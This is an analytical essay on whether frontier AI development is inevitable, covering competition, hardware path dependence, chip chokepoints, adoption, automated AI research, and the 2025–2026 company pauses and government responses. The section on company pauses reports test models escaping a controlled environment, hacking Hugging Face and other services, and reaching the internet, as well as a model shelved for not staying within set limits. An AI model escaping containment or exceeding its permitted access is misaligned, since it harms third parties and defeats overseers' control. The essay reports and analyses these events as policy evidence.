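Rival companies now reach similar capabilities within months of each other. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led Epoch AI's index for about a year, and Epoch AI reports that no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 lead changes since February 2024 and reports that the median leader lasted about seven weeks. The count is of models, so it may include cases where a company's new model overtook its older one.

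Open-weight and Chinese AI models trail the leading models by months. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Its earlier estimate was three months. The real gap may be larger, because *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests seem to understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

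This is good evidence that frontier AI doesn't depend on any one company. If the leading company had stopped work in 2025, another would probably have reached the same level within months. But it is weak evidence that separate groups would have discovered the same technology independently, because these companies share so much:

- **Papers.** They all build on the transformer, which Google described publicly.
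- **Staff.** The eight researchers who introduced the transformer all later left Google for other companies, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.
- **Chips and data.** Most companies train on chips from the same few suppliers and on text from the same web.
- **Each other's models.** A developer can train a model on a rival's answers, which is much easier than working out how to produce them.

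The companies have even shared a mistake. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data, but it put too much weight on size. Over the next two years several developers built models that were too large for their data, including DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion adjustable numbers. DeepMind corrected the rule in 2022 with Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size and trained on more than four times as much text. It used the same computing power and performed better. This correction is the second change in the table above. Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows which rule many developers followed, but developers in those years can't all have arrived at similar models by finding the one efficient design.

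Reasoning models followed a similar pattern. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. DeepSeek's researchers did a lot of original work, but unlike independent inventors, they already knew that the approach could succeed.

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue that researchers should not assume the current form of AI was inevitable, and should look for points where small decisions had large effects. Google's decision to publish the transformer is a good candidate. If Google had kept it secret, other companies might have found something similar a few years later, or built on a different design. We can't tell which, because no company has developed frontier AI without access to the others' ideas.

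Through the same connections, an influential paper or a shared supplier can change the direction of the whole industry. These connections also make it much harder for one company to hold the industry back by stopping alone.

### The hardware lottery

Companies may also build similar models because the available chips favour one design. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out most of the important methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to running them. Graphics processing units (GPUs), designed for video games, turned out to be very good at the necessary calculations. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats.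 A year later another team did comparable work with a few GPUs.

Transformers, GPUs and programming tools have since reinforced one another:

1. An LSTM has to read a text one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the words at once during training. GPUs do many calculations simultaneously, so they suit transformers better.
2. As companies bought more GPUs to train transformers, Nvidia, the largest designer of these chips, added features that made transformers run faster.
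3. Programmers wrote and refined software for running transformers on Nvidia's chips.
4. A researcher with a different idea now has to compete with all this accumulated work, often on chips that suit the idea badly.

These are increasing returns to adoption, as in Arthur's model of two competing technologies. AI development faces a further obstacle, because some ideas show their value only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could perform worse than its rivals in small experiments but better in large ones. A researcher with such an idea would need someone to risk millions of dollars on it despite poor early results.

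The transformer's success wasn't just luck. Gundlach and colleagues measured its advantage over LSTMs by counting calculations rather than hours, so that advantage doesn't come from running faster on GPUs. But they found very little research on how best to scale up LSTMs, while researchers spent years learning this for transformers, so, as with the steam car, we can't tell how good LSTMs could have become.

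This combination has challengers. When a text doubles in length, the part of a transformer that compares words with each other does about four times as much work. Mamba, a design that researchers introduced in 2023, does only twice as much. In 2025 the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot released models that use methods of this general kind in three out of four layers and keep the transformer's method in the rest. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. Nvidia's customers can therefore switch to other chips, at least if they can afford to adapt their software. The transformer seems more firmly established than Nvidia's chips, because most of its challengers modify it instead of replacing it.

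Something like the hardware lottery may now be affecting software engineering. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) describes how AI agents increasingly plan, write and test software, and argues that this creates new economic and technological path dependencies. Agents are likely to work best in programming languages they have seen many examples of. People who use agents then have a reason to choose those languages, which produces more examples, and a better new language may struggle to attract users. But agents could also make it much cheaper to rewrite programs for a different chip, which would weaken Nvidia's hold. It isn't yet clear which effect is stronger.

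### Points of control

Frontier AI is easier to govern than the many small improvements made in a paper mill, because it depends on equipment that very few companies can make. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the specialised memory those chips need. Developers also need data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect, since inspectors monitor uranium and plutonium because they can't monitor physicists' knowledge.

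Restrictions on chips might also slow progress in algorithms. If the best algorithms help mainly at large scale, a developer with fewer chips gains less from them and also finds it harder to discover new ones. Scarcity also gives chip suppliers more influence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, yet demand for AI models' output seems to be growing much faster than supply.

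Efficiency gradually erodes this control. Epoch AI guesses that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, but considers anything from twofold to fiftyfold plausible. Suppose a government regulates every training run above the size needed for some dangerous capability. The table shows how soon a developer could reach that capability with much less computing power:

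| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time until a tenth is enough | Time until a thousandth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 3 years |
| Fiftyfold | 7 months | 21 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, within a few years a fixed limit would miss most new models that have the capability. A government could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but it would then have to inspect many more developers, most of them harmless.

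Small developers may not benefit this quickly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for very small training runs, algorithms became only about 20 times more efficient over the period they studied, which is less than hardware improved in a decade. But small developers can also copy larger ones through distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. In an early example, the small model kept 97% of the larger one's capabilities with only 3% of its training computation. And once a company publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without repeating the training.

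The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that preventing the spread of AI is a brittle strategy because it relies on a single chokepoint, and recommends spreading defences across society instead. The two approaches can work together. Control over chips can influence who develops a capability first and how soon, and others can use the delay to prepare. But if open models keep trailing by only four months, there will be very little time to repair a country's vulnerable software.

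### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

People disagree about whether gradual progress in AI is reassuring. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it mostly is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject technological determinism and predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish better AI methods from useful products, and both from slow changes in how people work. American factories, for example, got large productivity gains from electricity only after their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the staff.

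"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, which gives people time to correct a system before everyone relies on it.

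Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI does more of this, companies and governments have less reason to consider what people want. Each change may look sensible on its own. A company that lets AI make its purchasing decisions saves money, and a ministry that uses AI to draft laws works faster. But people could lose their influence over both without choosing to give it up, and those who tried to resist would have less economic and political power.

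Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario is too deterministic. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the losses worse but none that slows them down, such as strikes, protests or new political parties. He expects AI to provoke major social conflict, perhaps even before the most advanced systems arrive. This is a fair criticism, since people have often organised against technologies that threatened their work. But resistance can fail, and workers have less bargaining power once an employer can replace them.

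Evidence on adoption is mixed: use of generative AI grew fast from a low base, but most work still didn't involve it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. By August 2025, a later survey by the researchers they cite put use at about 55% of adults and nearly 6% of work hours.

Adoption in programming has been much faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $65 billion by August 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this growth to coding and work by AI agents. No comparable revenue growth accompanied early electrification. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back AI progress.

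These figures are evidence against decades of delay in programming, where people can test the results quickly and undo most mistakes. They are much weaker evidence about medicine or law. They also don't show that people are losing influence, because a programmer who uses AI all day may still make the important decisions. A better test of *Gradual Disempowerment* would track workers' share of national income and how often people overrule an AI system's recommendations.

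### If AI automates AI research

AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress by improving their successors. Epoch AI explains that whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much extra research improves the software. Suppose a company's AI systems do all its research, and doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many of them. If doubling the total research done so far quadruples efficiency, the company gets four times as many researchers. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work, but they finish in half the time, so progress keeps accelerating. If doubling the research raises efficiency by only 41%, the next doubling takes 41% longer and progress slows down.

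Existing estimates fall on both sides of the dividing line. They may also overstate the contribution of research, because some past gains came from more computing power. Epoch AI's essay leans against an explosive acceleration for this reason but doesn't rule it out. Data could be another limit, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that it would only slow the process. Patel and Han note that automated researchers could test many improvements to data by training models and comparing them.

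Narayanan and Kapoor believe their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because hospitals and factories would still need time to adapt. This is less convincing for AI companies, which can adopt their own systems immediately, have staff who already understand them, and usually don't need a regulator's permission. Rapid progress would also put pressure on more cautious users. At the recent pace of 15 index points a year, a hospital that spends two years testing a model is 30 points behind when it starts using it. If progress were twice as fast, the gap would be 60 points, and the hospital's managers would have a stronger reason to cut the tests short.

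Kulveit and colleagues think automated research would remove human influence where it is especially important. Researchers can currently refuse to do work they consider dangerous, as biologists did in 1974, and they can warn the public. A company whose AI systems did most of the research would depend much less on researchers' cooperation. Faster change might be easier to notice, however. People who lost their jobs within two years would have a clearer reason to organise than people who lost them over twenty, but much less time to do it.

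## Attempts to slow or redirect AI in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 several AI companies interrupted their own work and asked governments to slow the whole industry. These events test the determinist argument on the technology it is now mostly about. If rivals punish those who abstain, we would expect a company that holds back alone to give up soon and a country that is ahead to refuse to slow down. We would also expect any delays to be short, and companies to resume building the same thing afterward.

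### A promise to pause alone

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for the models it was about to build. It rewrote the policy containing this promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The determinist argument predicts this very well. Anthropic gave up little by making the promise in 2023, when its models were far less capable, and dropped it as pausing came to look like a bigger sacrifice. But the new policy implies that a company with a large enough lead could still stop without losing too much, so how much a company loses by pausing depends on how close its rivals are.

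### What the companies paused

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stopped part of its training while it secured its research systems. In September, another of its models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused again.

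Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in the summer. In November it went further and postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models it planned to release | Two weeks, but its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs, tests and product work |
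| Anthropic, summer | Its riskier reinforcement learning, and outside tests of hacking skills | Several weeks for the training | Less risky training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, tests and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days | Work with less capable models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller-scale research |

The pauses were costly, and OpenAI says the stricter security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws in the software and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. It announced the resumption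 on 23 October, when Reuters published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Rivals can hardly base their own restraint on a pause if they learn three weeks late that it has ended.

The longest pause lasted only six weeks. Frontier models have recently gained about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a six-week pause would set them back by less than two points, even if all progress stopped. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to his proposals. The median leading model has kept its lead for only about seven weeks, so a company can lose first place because of a six-week delay that makes little difference to the technology.

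The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the limits people had set for it. A delayed release may not slow research at all, because a company can still use the unreleased model to write code and run experiments for the next one. The delay could even speed research up if the company uses the spare computing power for more experiments.

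Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic changed direction, for example by giving up agents that act on their own in favour of tools that people closely supervise. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That may change which improvements come first, but Anthropic is still building increasingly capable general-purpose AI.

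Determinists can fairly say they expected all this. So can anyone who thinks steering is possible but requires sacrifices, because companies acting alone have good reason to keep their pauses short. The November delay fits the determinist argument least well. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports Amodei's statement that no security incident caused it, so Anthropic gave up time when nothing had forced it to. A harder test would be whether it extends the delay in January while its rivals release better models.

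### Asking for a speed limit

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI research could soon become automated and progress too fast for people to understand or control. The statement also said that every company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, such as ways to check whether other countries are complying, but they didn't ask for a pause itself.

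The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics accused them of being naive about China and of asking Washington to stop work that their industry could stop itself. The second criticism misses the point of the statement, because people can want a rule that binds everyone and still have good reasons not to stop first. That criticism would apply much better to a company that was years ahead of its competitors.

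Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a similar case on 12 September and proposed three steps. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes them:

1. Companies give independent evaluators lasting access, like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, with some relief from the competition laws that might forbid such an agreement.
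3. Governments seek a wider agreement, above all with China, that allows for secret cheating.

Rivals responded quickly, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. But eleven weeks later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. The endorsements did not require the companies to give anything up, and if the argument is right, companies will readily praise restraint that no one can enforce.

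On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that Congress pass a law requiring risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and letting regulators block models that lack adequate safeguards. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first. He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, with an exception for safety research.

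The waiting period is an interesting proposal because it slows AI development most when development is fastest. Suppose that each model helps to build its successor, and that the company has to wait before starting:

| Time to build each model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

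A 90-day wait would limit such a chain to about four models a year, however good AI became at research. But a company could make each new model a bigger advance on the last, and it could continue its research with the older model during the wait.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders instead proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become. Companies could pass these limits only after proving that their safeguards work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of regulation and small ones can't. He has a point about cost, although a law could exempt companies that train only small models. Amodei's company also stands to gain if the rules keep new competitors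 out.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts it would be strict enough. He thinks a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed very little. He also says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This matters because companies will hold back only if they can tell whether their rivals are doing so too.

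### What governments did

The US federal government has mostly refused to slow AI, though in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. California passed a safety law for frontier models that September, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he calls superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

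He did support a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a White House accord. Officials met the companies again in early December and set deadlines, which are listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the year each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal controls, and a board committee should have met to review compliance.

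Audits could make later restraint easier by showing companies what their rivals are doing, if the auditors publish enough. But the accord has no legal force, and none of these milestones limits what a company may train. The accord does little to change companies' incentives, because a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and on a dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two countries to compare methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent said they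 had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, while China reported that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

On the day Trump and Xi met, a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). The two governments are reducing the risk of misunderstandings while continuing to compete. The United States and the Soviet Union did much the same when they set up a hotline in 1963. The hotline helped them communicate in a crisis, but the number of nuclear warheads in the world roughly doubled over the next two decades or so.

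The chip restrictions probably affect the race more than the dialogue does. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most, according to Freedom Bunker. A single 90-day wait would use up a quarter of a twelve-month lead or half of a six-month one. If the restrictions widen the lead, American companies can slow down for longer without falling behind. But the government has shown no wish to use the lead this way, and the restrictions give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips.

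The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, and it can order the developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

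A fine of 3% equals about 11 days of revenue, which a company might accept in order to stay ahead. Losing European customers would hurt much more. The rules also apply to every company that sells in Europe, so a company that complies doesn't lose those customers to one that doesn't. Of the measures now in force, the threat of losing these customers comes closest to the penalty that makes restraint stable in a game between two rivals. But the rules don't limit how capable a model can be, and it is much less clear how far they apply to a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

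### Does full automation have to win?

Policies on the pace of AI development don't settle what kind of AI companies should build. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will assist workers for a while because its abilities are limited, but they expect AI that replaces workers to prevail in the long run. According to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, when Barnett was asked whether automating all work is ethical, he replied that if society becomes much richer, this "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs".

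An example with invented numbers shows both the strength of their economic argument and its limits. A worker who earns $50 an hour uses $5 of AI an hour to process 20 insurance claims, which costs $2.75 a claim. The worker catches all the mistakes. An AI agent working alone costs $1 a claim, but the insurer also has to pay for the agent's mistakes:

| Claims the agent gets wrong | Cost per claim if a mistake costs $40 | Cost per claim if a mistake costs $200 |
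|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.00 | $11.00 |
| 2% | $1.80 | $5.00 |
| 0.5% | $1.20 | $2.00 |

If each mistake costs $40, the agent becomes cheaper than the assisted worker once it gets fewer than about 4.4% of claims wrong. If a court makes insurers compensate customers generously, raising the cost of each mistake to $200, the agent's error rate has to fall below about 0.9%. The law therefore influences how long assistance remains competitive. But an agent that hardly ever makes mistakes outcompetes the assisted worker in either case, unless customers will pay extra to deal with a person or the government taxes the agent.

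Taxes already favour automation. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the American tax system took at least 25% of income from labour but only about 5% of income from equipment and software. A company may therefore automate a job even when a person could do it slightly more cheaply before tax. Some of the advantage that Barnett and colleagues attribute to the technology may come from tax law.

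Drago thinks people can steer AI towards assistance in two ways. First, few researchers can advance the frontier, so their choice of projects matters. He notes that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars. Second, workers who fear for their jobs will create a market for tools that keep them competitive. Both are plausible for now, but automated research would weaken the first, and mass unemployment would weaken the second.

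The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz make a more careful case for assistance in *Steering Technological Progress*. They argue that whether society should encourage innovations that raise demand for labour, even if this somewhat reduces total output, depends on how well the government can support people who lose out. If the government could tax the winners and pay the losers at no cost, it could let the economy grow as fast as possible and share the gains. The worse it is at redistributing those gains, the more it benefits from steering innovation towards raising wages.

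In their model, steering at first becomes more valuable as technology reduces the value of labour. Past a certain point, the value of steering falls because protecting wages sacrifices too much output, and the government does better to redistribute income. So a person can accept the founders' prediction about the distant future and still favour assistance today. A few decades of good wages would matter a great deal to the people who earned them, and a government could use that time to build a system for sharing the gains.

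Barnett and colleagues can point to the rapid growth of AI agents that write software. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems. But we can't tell from this figure alone whether AI is replacing programmers or assisting them, because a company could respond by employing fewer programmers or by having the same number build more software. We would also need to look at employment and wages.

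### Building protection first

Differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, requires less of rivals than a general slowdown does, because a country can improve its defences without giving up its own progress.

Protective and dangerous AI technologies are hard to separate. The ability to find software flaws helps both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them. Developers may not be able to create the protective ability without the dangerous one, but they can influence who uses it first. OpenAI's agents found flaws in open-source software before the company resumed training, and OpenAI told the software's maintainers.

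In late November Anthropic reported that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. According to Ya Libnan, the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. The early warning may give engineers time to change the standards before anyone can use the attack. If a criminal group with a similar model had found a more practical attack, people might have learned of it only from the damage. Who finds a flaw first can therefore matter a great deal, even if every capable model would eventually find it.

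A slower pace helps only if companies spend the extra time on protection. Amodei wants them to use it to improve security, train models to behave safely, study how models work internally and test them. But research on making models follow instructions also makes them more useful, so customers may want more powerful models sooner.

### Steering what people do with AI

A person can also accept that companies will automate most work and still think that society can decide what follows, including who owns the machines. A government could tax the owners' profits, give every citizen shares in the companies, or ban particular uses. The European Union already forbids some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment.

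The Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions is of this type, since both countries keep the technology and promise to limit how their armed forces use it. The main weakness of this approach is that breaches can be hard to detect. An observer can count missiles, but can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Rules about use work best where breaches leave a visible trace. A bank, for instance, has to record its lending decisions, so a regulator can check them for discrimination.

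Control over how AI is used also depends on political power. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right that automation will weaken citizens' influence, most people may no longer have much say by the time a society tries to steer that use. This is a good reason to settle questions of ownership early.

### When belief in inevitability makes it come true

Critics say that people who call full automation inevitable help bring it about. Drago thinks Mechanize needs researchers to believe it is inevitable so that they will work for the company. The belief could also lead two rival governments into a race that both would rather avoid, as in the game with two countries.

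Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the idea that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Yet he also writes that humanity is entering a dangerous passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". That claim could be self-fulfilling too, since the leader of a frontier company who tells governments that powerful AI is coming gives them a reason to race for it. He may still be right that it is coming, because a belief can be partly self-fulfilling and also have good evidence behind it.

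The employees' statement was partly an attempt to change expectations. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Many employees may have privately wanted a slower pace and assumed that few colleagues agreed. Once more than a thousand had signed, they knew that many did. Their employers could still lose customers by slowing down, so changed expectations alone would not be enough.

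Determinists can reply that false hope also does harm. Suppose a country can spend a sum of money on slowing AI or on preparing for it. Preparation is certain to be worth 30. Slowing AI is worth 100 if it works:

- If people think slowing AI has a 20% chance of success, they value it at 20 and choose preparation. If the chance would have been 40% once enough of them tried, their pessimism cost them 10.
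- If they think it has a 40% chance, they try it. If the chance is really 10% however many people try, their optimism costs them 20.

Anthropic's broken promise to pause is an example of the second mistake. Anyone who relied on it had less reason to press for a law, and by the time Anthropic dropped it in 2026, the industry was richer and the models were far more capable. Thezvi raises a related worry about Amodei's confidence that companies can build AI safely if they are careful enough. If that confidence is misplaced, it gives careful people a reason to join a race they might otherwise have opposed.

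Nobody knows how likely these attempts are to succeed, and the odds may depend on what people do. A government can limit the harm from being wrong by choosing measures that are useful whether or not AI slows down, such as repairing the software in hospitals and power stations. Inspecting AI companies is also useful either way, because a government that can't slow them still needs to know what to expect.
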